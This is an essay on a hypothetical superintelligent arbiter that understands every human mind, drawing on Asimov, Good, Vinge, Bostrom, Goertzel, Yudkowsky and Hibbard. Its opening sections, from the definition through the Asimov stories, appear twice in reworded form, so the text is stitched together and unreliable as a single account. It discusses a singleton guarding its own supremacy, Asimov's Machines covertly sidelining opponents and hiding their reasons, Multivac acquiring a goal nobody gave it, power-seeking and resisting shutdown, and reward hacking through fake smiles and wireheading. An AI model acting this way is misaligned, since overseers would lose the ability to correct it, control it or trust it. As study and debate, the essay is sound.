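# Superintelligence as a global arbiter that understands every human mind

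## What the scenario says and where it came from

A superintelligent global arbiter is a hypothetical machine that understands every living person and has the final say in their disputes. The idea comes from the literature on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which minds greater than human drive change that people cannot foresee. A superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Nobody has built such an arbiter or has a design that engineers could follow. There are a few proposals, most of them from the early 2000s, some earlier science fiction, and a long argument about whether anyone should want one.

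Suppose the machine keeps an up-to-date model of each of about eight billion people and uses these models to settle disputes, including divorces, patent cases and conflicts between countries. For example, two countries disagree over a dam. The government upstream wants electricity, and the farmers downstream want the river to reach them in June. A human mediator would have to rely on what the two delegations chose to reveal. The machine can tell from its models which minister is bluffing, what most of the farmers would accept in exchange for getting the water late, and which farmers would accept nothing because their dead are buried in the valley. It then imposes a settlement that nobody can appeal or successfully defy.

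The scenario makes two claims that are easily mistaken for one, though neither entails the other. The first is that a single mind could understand everyone, and the second is that such a mind should have the final say.

Isaac Asimov's 1958 short story *All the Troubles of the World* gives an example of understanding without formal authority. A computer called Multivac stores facts about four billion people and works out each day what they are likely to do next. It sends a list of probable crimes to a Central Board of Corrections, where human officials decide whom to watch and whom to arrest. Multivac also directs the economy, though, so it does have some authority. For authority without understanding, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, offers the example of a democratic world republic. Such a republic could levy taxes and draw borders everywhere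 on Earth while knowing no more about its citizens' inner lives than a tax office does now.

So a reader could welcome the machine's advice without accepting it as a judge. Even a perfect understanding of us would not by itself show that it should rule us. In practice, understanding people and ruling them may be harder to separate, because a machine that predicts people well enough may not need anyone to give it power.

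### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding a mind" can mean at least three things, and the proposals slide between them.

Emulation means a running copy of a mind, detailed enough to think as the original does. Its owner could question it and experiment on it, but the copy would not by itself explain anything, because it would be as hard to understand as the original.

A predictive model forecasts what someone will say or choose without copying how they think. The blog TeachPrivacy points to another Asimov story, "Franchise" (1955), in which a machine works out the result of an entire election from one voter, without needing to copy the rest of the electorate. Most of what companies and governments now know about people is predictive in this way, though much less impressive.

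Understanding someone's reasons is different again. It means knowing what they count for and against a choice, well enough to state their case in terms they would accept as their own. A judge may fully understand a defendant's motives after the crime, even though the judge could not have predicted it.

The Multivac story shows how a prediction can mislead people who don't know the reasons behind it. Officials learn that a man named Joseph Manners has a 12.3 percent probability of committing a crime worse than murder. They put him under observation and then under house arrest, and the probability rises to 17.3 percent. When they arrest him, it reaches 22.4 percent. They have no idea what his motive could be. The danger actually comes from his sixteen-year-old son, whose records Multivac files under his father's name until the son turns eighteen.

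The opposite trouble arises when people have no reasons to give. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov 1950), an official describes cotton buyers who pull a tuft from a bale, tease it, listen to it crackle, touch it with the tongue and name its class. The official explains that the story's great computers cannot replace the buyers, because the buyers cannot say how they do it. An engineer today would train a program on measured tufts and the buyers' verdicts, and the program might well match the buyers. But it would only be predicting their verdicts, and their reasons would be as obscure as before.

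The kind of understanding the arbiter needs depends on its task. A forecast may be enough to stop a murder, but to give a verdict that the losing side could recognise as fair, the arbiter would presumably need to understand people's reasons. Emulation is the most technically demanding kind, and it raises its own moral problem, because a copy that thinks like a person might also suffer like one.

### Where the machine would come from, and why there might be only one

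The standard account of how such a capable machine could arise comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, more often dated to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that human survival depended on building one early, and that one would probably be built by the end of the twentieth century, but none was.

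The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its lasting name in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) treated Good's runaway process as essential and called its arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers alone, in large networks that "wake up", in people joined closely to their machines, or through improvements to the biological brain. He did not expect such a machine to meet Good's proviso that it be docile, and thought it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

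Vinge also distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is like a human one but faster, from a "strongly" superhuman mind, which differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind running at great speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. If an arbiter thought a million times faster than a person, the figure Vinge used to illustrate speed, and gave each of eight billion people in turn as much undivided thought as a person could do in a day, it would need about 22 years. By then, many of the people it considered early on would have changed their minds or died. Speed in a single train of thought is therefore not enough, and the arbiter would also have to attend to a great many people at once or understand each of them in some much quicker way than people understand one another.

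Vinge defines the singularity as the point where human models fail, which is awkward for anyone who writes about the arbiter. By this definition, a confident description of how a superintelligence will judge disputes after the singularity is the kind of model that would fail. Writers on the subject know this, but most go ahead because they think it would be foolish not to try.

Nothing in Good or Vinge implies an arbiter, either, because an intelligence explosion could produce one supreme machine or many rivals. Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He writes that this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

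Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so might a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself, or a "transcending upload", which is a biological mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. An ordinary world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A singleton could contain many different agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he left open whether this would be good or bad.

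A global arbiter needs at least the first of those powers, because its verdicts are final only if nobody can overthrow it. It might use the second sparingly. Bostrom points out that a superintelligent singleton could make itself "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants", acting only to enforce certain background conditions such as basic security. People living under it might notice little more than that a war failed to start or that nobody managed to build a particular weapon. This is some comfort to those who picture an enormous bureaucracy, but less to anyone who thinks people should know who governs them.

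### Two stories by Asimov

"The Evitable Conflict" had already imagined a hidden ruler of this type. In 2052, a Machine runs the economy of each of four world regions, and famine, unemployment and war have ended. Deseret News (2026), retelling the story, says the Machines have "access to every point of humanity's data". In the story itself they have less, as the cotton buyers show. They know the economy, something of human psychology in general, and how particular executives behave.

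Small things start to go wrong. A steel company overproduces, and a canal falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices that the people involved belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are disobeying instructions to discredit the Machines, and he wants to outlaw the society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that disobedience is impossible. Whenever an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, the Machine uses that as data for the next problem. It learns how far he strays and in which direction, and adjusts its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. If a manager always produces a tenth more steel than he should, a Machine that needs 1,100 tons tells him to make 1,000.

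Calvin therefore reads the errors as deliberate. In her view, the Machines have judged that their own destruction would harm humanity, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence as gently as they can. No one voted to give them this authority, which grew out of their ability to predict, and they will not reveal that they are using it because the knowledge would make people unhappy.

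Byerley protests that Calvin is guessing, and he is right. When he put the problem to a Machine, it replied that the matter admitted of no explanation. A wise ruler that conceals its reasons would give that answer, but a faulty one might too, so nobody in the story can tell which they have. Byerley also complains that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that mankind never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces. I find this the weakest thing she says in the story, because the Machines, unlike a drought, single out the people who object to them.

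## What the scenario says and where it came from

A superintelligent global arbiter is a hypothetical machine that understands every living person and has the final say in their disputes. "Superintelligence" usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. The idea of the arbiter comes from the literature on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which minds greater than human drive change that people cannot foresee. Nobody has built one or has a design that engineers could follow. The idea appears in a few proposals, most of them from the first years of this century, and in some earlier science fiction. People have long argued about whether anyone should want such an arbiter.

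Suppose the machine keeps an up-to-date model of each of about eight billion people and uses these models to settle disputes, including those over divorces, patents and conflicts between countries. Two countries disagree over a dam. The government upstream wants electricity, and the farmers downstream want the river to reach them in June. A human mediator would have to rely on what the two delegations chose to reveal, but the machine can tell from its models which minister is bluffing, what most of the farmers would accept in exchange for a late flood, and which of them would accept nothing because their dead are buried in the valley. It then imposes a settlement that nobody can appeal or successfully defy.

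The scenario combines the claim that a single mind could understand everyone with the claim that such a mind should have the final say. Neither claim entails the other, though they are easy to confuse.

Isaac Asimov's 1958 short story *All the Troubles of the World* describes a computer that understands people but has no formal authority over them. The computer, Multivac, stores facts about four billion people and works out each day what they are likely to do next. It sends a list of probable crimes to a Central Board of Corrections, where human officials decide whom to watch and whom to arrest. Multivac also directs the economy, so the example is imperfect because it does have some power over people. A democratic world republic, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), could have authority without understanding. It could levy taxes and draw borders everywhere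 on Earth while knowing no more about its citizens' inner lives than a tax office does now.

A reader could welcome the machine as an adviser but refuse it as a judge. Even if it would understand us perfectly, that alone doesn't show that it should rule us. In practice, understanding and ruling may be harder to separate, because a machine that predicts people well enough may not need anyone to give it power.

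### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding a mind" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide between them.

An emulation is a running copy of a mind, detailed enough to think as the original does. Its owner could question it and experiment on it, but having the copy would not by itself explain how the mind works, because the copy would be as hard to understand as the original.

A predictive model forecasts what someone will say or choose without copying how they think. The blog TeachPrivacy points to another Asimov story, "Franchise" (1955), in which a machine works out the result of an entire election from one voter, without copying the rest of the electorate.

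Understanding someone's reasons is different again. It means knowing what they count for and against a choice, well enough to state their case in terms they would accept as their own. A judge may fully understand a defendant's motives after the crime without having been able to predict it.

The Multivac story shows how badly a prediction can mislead people who don't know the reasons behind it. Officials learn that there is a 12.3 percent probability of a crime worse than murder, and that the suspect is Joseph Manners. The probability rises to 17.3 percent after they put him under observation and then house arrest, and to 22.4 percent after they arrest him. The officials know of no motive. The danger actually comes from his sixteen-year-old son, whom Multivac files under his father's name until he turns eighteen.

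The opposite problem arises when people have no reasons to give. In *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), an official describes cotton buyers who classify a bale by pulling out a tuft, teasing it, listening to it crackle and touching it with the tongue. The buyers cannot say how they do it, so the official explains that the story's computers cannot replace them. An engineer today would train a program on measurements of tufts and the buyers' verdicts, and it might well match the buyers. But the program would only be predicting their verdicts, and their reasons would be as obscure as before.

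The sense of "understand" that matters depends on the arbiter's task. A forecast may be enough to stop a murder, but the arbiter would presumably need to grasp people's reasons to give a verdict that the losing side could recognise as fair. Emulation is the most technically demanding, and it raises a separate moral problem because a copy that thinks like a person might also suffer like one.

### Where the machine would come from, and why there might be only one

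The standard account of how such a capable machine could arise comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers date it to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that human survival depended on building one early, and that one would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

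In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called the arrival of this runaway process a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The term caught on. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, but he also allowed for large networks that "wake up", people joined closely to their machines, and improvements to the biological brain. He had no faith in Good's proviso about docility, because he thought such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

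Vinge also distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is like a human mind but faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which differs in quality. He doubted that a dog's mind running at great speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. If a mind thought a million times faster than a person, the figure Vinge used to illustrate speed, and spent a day of its own time on each of eight billion people in turn, it would need about 22 years to get through them all. By then, many of the people it considered early on would have changed their minds or died. A global arbiter would therefore have to attend to a great many people at once, or have some much quicker way of understanding each of them than people have of understanding one another.

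Under Vinge's definition, human models fail at the singularity, so any confident description of how a superintelligent arbiter will judge disputes afterwards would fail too.

Nothing in Good or Vinge implies an arbiter, either. An intelligence explosion could produce one supreme machine or many rivals. Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In his account, a singleton could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

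The definition of a singleton is broad. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so might a universal, self-enforcing moral code or a "transcending upload", a biological mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could also contain many different agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, which could be good or bad.

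A global arbiter needs at least the first of those powers, because a verdict is final only if nobody can overthrow the judge. It might use the second sparingly. Bostrom points out that a superintelligent singleton could make itself "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants", acting only to enforce background conditions such as basic security. People living under it might notice little beyond a war that fails to start or a weapon that nobody manages to build. This is some comfort to those who picture an enormous bureaucracy, but less to anyone who thinks the governed ought to know who governs them.

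### Two stories by Asimov

"The Evitable Conflict", the story with the cotton buyers, had already described a hidden ruler of this type. In 2052, each of four world regions has a Machine that runs its economy, and famine, unemployment and war have ended. Deseret News (2026), in retelling the story, says the Machines have "access to every point of humanity's data". In the story itself, they know only the economy, something of human psychology in general, and how particular executives behave.

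Small things start to go wrong. A steel company overproduces, and a canal falls two months behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices that people involved belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit the Machines, and he wants to outlaw the society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that disobedience cannot work. Whenever an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, the Machine learns how far he strays and in which direction, and it adjusts its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. If a manager always produces a tenth more steel than he should, the Machine tells him to make 1,000 tons when 1,100 are needed.

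Calvin therefore concludes that the errors are deliberate. She thinks the Machines have judged that their own destruction would harm humanity, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence as gently as they can. They will not say so, because knowing it would make people unhappy. The Machines' ability to predict has given them an authority that nobody voted for.

Byerley protests that Calvin is guessing, and he is right. When he put the problem to a Machine, it replied that the matter admitted of no explanation. A wise ruler concealing its reasons would give that answer, but a faulty one might too, so nobody in the story can tell which they have. Byerley also complains that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that mankind never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces. This reply is weak because the Machines single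 out the people who oppose them, which a drought does not do.

The Multivac story, eight years later, focuses much more on what people give up by being known. At eighteen, every citizen fills in forms about their innermost thoughts and most secret deeds. Lying is useless because false answers don't fit the pattern of the rest. In return, people get safety, prosperity and a public booth where anyone may bring Multivac a personal problem. The arrangement seems to satisfy nearly everyone except Multivac, which plans a crime considered worse than murder, its own destruction. It chose the Manners family because the son resembled a messenger with access to the building, and when the boy came to a booth for help, it told him which lever to pull. When an official asks what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die. In Asimov's arrangement, the officials keep every formal power, but they act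 on information that only the machine can supply, and it has acquired a goal that none of them gave it.

### The mailing lists

By the late 1990s people were arguing, much of the time by email, about such machines as things that someone might actually build. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity with Vinge for two weeks in September on the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. One of the questions was whether humans could understand posthumans, the minds that might come after them. The arbiter scenario raises the reverse question of whether a superintelligence could understand humans.

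Another participant was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who later ran his own list, SL4. *Creating Friendly AI*, his long treatise on how to build a benevolent AI, included a warm endorsement from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later became one of his critics. Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) discussed arguments by several SL4 posters, including Rafal Smigrodzki, whose test for an ethical system was simply to find rules that people will accept. Yudkowsky read a draft and complained that it did not do his theory justice. Goertzel revised the draft's account of the theory but admitted that he was still not certain he fully understood it.

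The main versions of the arbiter thus come from a small circle of people who read one another's drafts. They disagreed sharply about what the machine should value, but much less about whether machines far more intelligent than people were coming. Their exchanges offer little to persuade a reader who doubts that such machines are coming.

The four most important proposals from those years came from Goertzel and Yudkowsky. Goertzel proposed the Universal Mind Simulator, an AI whose sub-units each study and simulate other minds, and the Singularity Steward, a guardian, slightly smarter than people, that blocks dangerous technology. Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop, a superintelligence that acts as the operating system of all human space, and coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The table compares these proposals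 with Asimov's two machines.

| Version | What it knows | What it decides | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Machines of Asimov | The world economy, and how far each executive tends to disobey | Production, and quietly who keeps a position of influence | Public office and the feeling of being in charge |
| Multivac, also by Asimov | Facts and confessed thoughts of four billion people | The running of the economy, and whose name goes on the list of likely criminals | Surveillance, arrests and the law |
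| Universal Mind Simulator | Other minds, through sub-units that simulate them | Nothing fixed in advance; the hope is that knowing others makes it benevolent | Whatever its benevolence recommends |
| Singularity Steward | Surveillance data on everyone, perhaps brain scans | Which technologies are too dangerous to allow | Ordinary life, roughly as it is |
| Sysop | Enough about events everywhere to detect coercion | Whether an act needs someone's consent and lacks it | Everything that people do by consent |
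| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want with more knowledge and longer thought | What to do where those wishes agree | Matters on which those wishes diverge |

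## The proposal that knowing every mind would make a machine benevolent

Most of the machines in the table use their knowledge of people as a tool. Multivac uses it to predict crimes, and the Sysop uses it to detect coercion. Goertzel hoped that the Universal Mind Simulator, a machine built around the study of other minds, might also come to respect them.

Goertzel described the Universal Mind Simulator near the end of *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. The paper describes two courses for humanity under the slogan "AI Buddha versus AI Big Brother". The simulator is a design for AI Buddha, which starts with a few broad ethical principles and repeatedly rewrites its own program until it is vastly superintelligent. AI Big Brother is Goertzel's other name for the guardian, the Singularity Steward.

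Goertzel found AI Buddha more appealing than the guardian but also riskier. He thought a guardian designed to stay as it is would be much easier to engineer. He admitted that nobody knew what would happen to the goals of a machine that kept rewriting itself. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee that people could go on living as they do now. His own values ruled out lying about this or going ahead against most people's wishes, so he wanted to persuade them that the risk was worth taking.

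### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel started with happiness as the machine's goal and added to it each time he saw how the result could go wrong. A machine that only maximised happiness might turn the universe into an unending wave of pleasure, with no life or thought left in it. So he added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Unchanging bliss would no longer meet the machine's goals, because nothing in it grows.

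But a machine that wanted only happiness and growth could painlessly kill unhappy or unproductive people and replace them with better ones. People are so far from being as happy as possible that, in Goertzel's words, they are "basically begging to be transcended". He therefore added choice, meaning that sentient beings should be free to decide their own future, even if they choose misery or stagnation. He called the result the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

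A machine usually can't maximise happiness, growth and choice all at once, so it has to trade them off. It would maximise something like aH + bG + cC, where H, G and C are the total amounts of happiness, growth and choice, and a, b and c are the weights it gives them. Goertzel did not specify the weights, and he admitted that happiness and choice are hard to define.

He did give a rule for conflicts, which an arbiter needs most. When two beings want incompatible things, the machine sides with the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe. In the dispute over the dam, suppose that the electricity would supply a new city with a university and a film industry, while the farmers would go on growing the same crops. The government's choice would lead to more growth. But the choice of the farmers who refuse any deal because of the graves in the valley might lead to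 more happiness, if losing the graves would cause enough grief. The verdict would then depend on how much weight the machine gives to happiness and to growth, which he did not specify.

Goertzel's rule for conflicts looks worse when the machine is a party to the dispute. He considered the case in which superhuman AIs conclude that the matter and energy now devoted to humans would produce more joy and growth if used for something else. He answered that people's choice to remain human would still count but could be overridden, because he denied that free choice was an absolute commandment. If a machine can grow and enjoy itself far more than a person can, the rule would presumably favour the machine nearly every time.

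He also described a variant, Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, that puts choice first and considers joy and growth only when choices conflict. This would not protect the humans in that case, because it would still settle the conflict by joy and growth. Goertzel objected instead that if everyone chose to live alone in a video game, no choices would conflict, and the machine would have to let them refuse happiness and growth forever.

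Goertzel considered adding compassion to his list of goals but decided that it would follow from the others, because being good to people usually gets them to contribute to the joy and growth of the universe. He traced human compassion to small tribes, whose members survived better if they kept one another alive. He said this explains only a moderate level of compassion, and he thought the absolute compassion of the Buddha or Mother Teresa was a less likely result. His AI Buddha might therefore be much less compassionate than its name suggests. The tribal explanation also depends on people needing one another, and a superintelligent machine might not need people.

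### From simulation to respect

The Universal Mind Simulator would be a version of Novamente, an AI system that Goertzel and his collaborators were developing. Novamente consists of many semi-autonomous units, each containing a population of software agents that draw on shared knowledge. Goertzel wanted the machine's ethics to come from how it was built as well as from what its teachers told it.

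The builders would first give the machine joy, growth and choice as explicit goals. They would raise it somewhat like a child, teaching it by example and scolding it when it behaved badly, but they would also inspect and change its internal workings. The same goals would shape its smaller processes. For example, the process that invents new concepts would receive a reward when a concept contained a lot of new pattern, which is a kind of growth, and when thinking about the concept tended to make the machine feel good. The builders would then add sub-units for studying and simulating other minds, to give the machine the information it needed to spread joy and growth among them.

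Goertzel believed that this would leave the machine's structure "implicitly oriented toward the respecting of all minds". He referred readers to a companion essay, *The All-Seeing A(I)*, for the design. His online collection, *Essays*, lists it with the subtitle *Universal Mind Simulation as a Possible Path to Stably Benevolent Superhuman AI*.

The sub-units would probably supply useful information, since even a doctor who wants to help a patient has to find out where it hurts. The claim that studying minds would make the machine respect them is much less plausible. An intelligence agency may assign an analyst to each foreign leader to read the leader's speeches, collect medical gossip and predict what the leader will do next. The agency then has sub-units that study other minds, just as the machine would, yet it might be planning to overthrow some of those leaders.

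Goertzel's argument about choice has the same weakness. He thought Novamente's design already embodied the value of choice, because its agents make their own choices within limits the whole system imposes. Soldiers also make their own choices within limits their army imposes, but this does not make the army respect the choices of the people it invades.

Simulating people might do more to make the machine benevolent if it felt what it simulated. When people vividly imagine someone else's pain, they often feel some of it, and they may help partly to make the feeling stop. Human sympathy also seems limited partly because people can keep only a few others in mind, and the machine might not have that limit. If simulating a miserable person made the machine miserable too, it would have a reason to make that person happier.

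However, it would also have a reason to stop simulating that person, just as many people change the channel during a famine appeal. Novamente's rewards might make this more likely, because a process rewarded for pleasant thoughts has little reason to dwell on the suffering of strangers. The builders could try to correct this by rewarding the machine for relieving the misery it finds, but they would then be building in the benevolence directly, and the simulations would only help the machine act on it.

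Goertzel also needed the machine not to adopt every attitude it found in people. He thought belief in God was ethically undesirable and considered it his responsibility to keep it out of any artificial mind people might create, although he knew that the vast majority of people hold it. A Universal Mind Simulator would contain billions of models of believers. It would have to represent their faith without sharing it, yet come to value their lives as they do. Simulation alone can't explain why it would adopt one attitude and not the other, so its builders would have to give it goals that made the difference.

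### Why abstract principles might survive

Those goals would also have to last while the machine repeatedly rewrote itself. Goertzel said he had a strong feeling that abstract principles would survive this better than specific rules. He thought rules such as "Don't kill humans" and "Don't eat yellow snow" were relatively unlikely to last.

Goertzel borrowed the term "attractor" from the theory of dynamical systems, where it means a pattern that tends to arise from many different starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. He thought that some principles are attractors for many kinds of system, including minds that rewrite themselves, but that specific rules depend too much on the circumstances that produced them. He described the ethics of modern Americans as a web of compromises and expected it to be rather different within a couple of hundred years, even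 without superintelligence. Joy, growth and choice seemed to him much more widespread. He argued that the universe keeps producing new patterns, and that evolution has produced creatures with stronger wills and a greater capacity for joy.

This is weak evidence for a benevolent machine, because evolution has also produced creatures with a greater capacity for pain. Goertzel noticed that his principle fitted modern urban America better than many other cultures, and he admitted projecting his own culture onto the future. He thought this might be reasonable, since America and similar countries were doing most of the work to create that future. This might not reassure people elsewhere, whose minds the machine is also supposed to respect.

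Goertzel used the same argument against Yudkowsky, who wanted a machine to have "humaneness", meaning the qualities people wish they had more of, such as compassion and curiosity. He thought humaneness was too messy a collection of human attitudes to survive radical self-improvement. He had already argued in 2002 that Yudkowsky's approach would impose an artificial hierarchy of values, which was very unlikely to survive drastic increases in intelligence because it did not fit the structure of a mind.

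Bad principles can be abstract too. Goertzel gave the example of a lust for power, which he thought would quite likely persist through repeated rewriting because it is simple and abstract. He didn't expect a machine to acquire this lust unless someone programmed it in. Bostrom and others have since argued that nobody would need to program it in, because power is useful for almost any goal. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems still has a reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching it off.

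A principle may also survive because it rules out very little. Goertzel saw no use in values too abstract to have any content, but he also thought it unreasonable to ask such minds to follow any particular judgment about any particular situation. He thought people could ask only that a machine's ethical system tend, as a whole, toward joy, growth and choice. This would be an odd standard for a judge, because the farmers could not complain that the verdict on their dam was wrong as long as the machine's verdicts had the right tendency overall.

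Goertzel wanted to test his view through experiments on simpler self-modifying AIs, though he warned that the results would have limited value because a superintelligence would overturn earlier expectations. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee that advanced AI would be friendly to humans, but they denied that the only options were to hold AI back or plunge recklessly into the unknown.

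### Understanding without caring

The most general objection to Goertzel's hope is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means. One paper on the thesis, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, defines an artificial intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in varied and general situations, without specifying what the goals are. With a small change, a chess program that searches for the best moves will search just as thoroughly for the worst ones.

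The thesis seems to apply to knowledge of people as well. A con man who courts lonely widows has to know how each one misses her husband, what she is ashamed of, and when she will be ready to sign over her money. He may understand her better than her children do, and could probably explain her reasons in terms she would accept as her own. Caring about her would make him worse at defrauding her. Psychologists distinguish the ability to work out what someone feels from the tendency to feel it with them, and the con man needs only the ability.

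The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a caring superintelligence is impossible or even unlikely. But it does mean that the builders can't count on knowledge alone to produce one. Goertzel also wanted to teach the machine its goals and build them into its processes, so the objection weakens his claim about what the simulations would contribute more than his whole plan.

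In 2004, Goertzel accepted much of the reasoning behind the thesis. Partly agreeing with the philosopher David Hume, he wrote that reason draws conclusions from premises, and that the most basic ethical premises have to be chosen nonrationally. On this view, a machine could not derive benevolence from any number of facts about eight billion people.

Smigrodzki revised his test for ethical rules so that it no longer mentioned acceptance. Any set of rules would pass if following them achieved their stated goals. Goertzel pointed out that a system fit for a psychopath could pass, because it might be perfectly rational and consistent. It failed the original test because most people would refuse to accept it. A machine that could simulate everyone would know in advance that most people would refuse, but it would need some further reason to let their refusal stop it.

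*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) continued the argument with a debate about the safety of artificial general intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the subject, at the time. Goertzel was willing in practice to separate a system's goals from its methods of pursuing them, but he called some goals "STUPID" and out of harmony with the cosmos.

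A machine can pursue a pointless goal very well, so "stupid" can't mean that the machine is bad at getting what it wants. If Goertzel meant that the goal clashes with the way the universe tends to go, the machine could agree and carry on, unless it already wanted to be in harmony with the universe. His reply is stronger if he meant that such goals would rarely arise or last in a very intelligent mind. That is a claim about what self-modifying machines would be like, and testing it requires the experiments he had proposed in 2004. He and Yudkowsky still disagree. In October 2025, Goertzel published *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a response to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares.

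Some philosophers would reject the thesis for a different reason. They believe that there are moral truths and that nobody can fully grasp one without being moved to act on it. If they are right, a mind that understood everything would have to be good. But both beliefs are controversial, and they give little support to the Universal Mind Simulator, because the machine would be moved by knowledge of right and wrong, which it might not gain by studying every human mind.

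The name "AI Buddha" suggests another route, in which compassion comes from insight into oneself. Shanahan (2011) imagined a "post-reflective" superintelligence that had confronted the difference between appearance and reality and gained an insight that humans find hard to reach. In his view, people have an inbuilt commitment to dividing the world into a self and everything else, which an artificial mind might overcome. A machine with no self to look after might have no motive to exploit anyone, but it might also have no motive to help. It could reach this state without simulating any people.

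### Hibbard's happiness detector

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to build concern for people into the machine from the start by making human happiness its goal. He set out his basic position in a 2001 article, "Super-intelligent Machines", and developed it in a book of the same name. In his proposal, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not.

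This avoids the gap in Goertzel's argument, because the machine's ability to recognise happiness directly controls what it is rewarded for. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could produce signs of happiness without actual happiness. If it values whatever its detector classifies as a smile, it might do best by filling space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, which would be far easier than making people happy.

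Hibbard replied in June 2006 that a superintelligent machine would read expressions better than humans do, so it would not mistake a tiny picture for a happy person. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might accurately distinguish the pictures from happy people and still pursue the pictures. Its detector would learn from examples in which smiling and being happy mostly go together, and those examples can't determine which of the two the machine will pursue once it can produce one without the other.

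Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange. Hibbard's reply shows that the machine would understand happiness, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on denying that. Even with a detector that measured real happiness, the machine might decide to drug everyone. Goertzel had tried to guard against such outcomes by adding growth and choice to happiness.

*The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's annotated list of his own writings, describes his later work on a related failure called wireheading. A machine wireheads when it deludes itself to get its reward, for instance by holding a photograph of a cheerful crowd in front of its camera. In a 2012 paper, Hibbard proposed defining the machine's goals in terms of its model of the world instead of its sensor readings. The photograph would then not increase its reward, because its model would still contain the same unhappy people.

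Hibbard considers wireheading solved, but his solution does not obviously answer Yudkowsky's objection. The microscopic smiles would be real objects, so an accurate model would include them. Someone would still have to specify which things in the model count as happiness.

In September 2012, Hibbard published a note titled *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. In December, the Singularity Institute gave him a prize for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour, although he had published critiques of its theories in 2003 and 2005. He became a research associate there the same month.

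Hibbard worried more about what AI could do to society and politics than about technical failures. He wanted the public to learn about the technology and exercise "collective, democratic control" over it. He favoured regulating AI but not banning it, and he campaigned for developers to be open about the purpose and methods of their systems. Goertzel doubted that an American-style democratic process was the best way to choose a superintelligence's principles, though he did not want one person or a tiny research team to choose them either.

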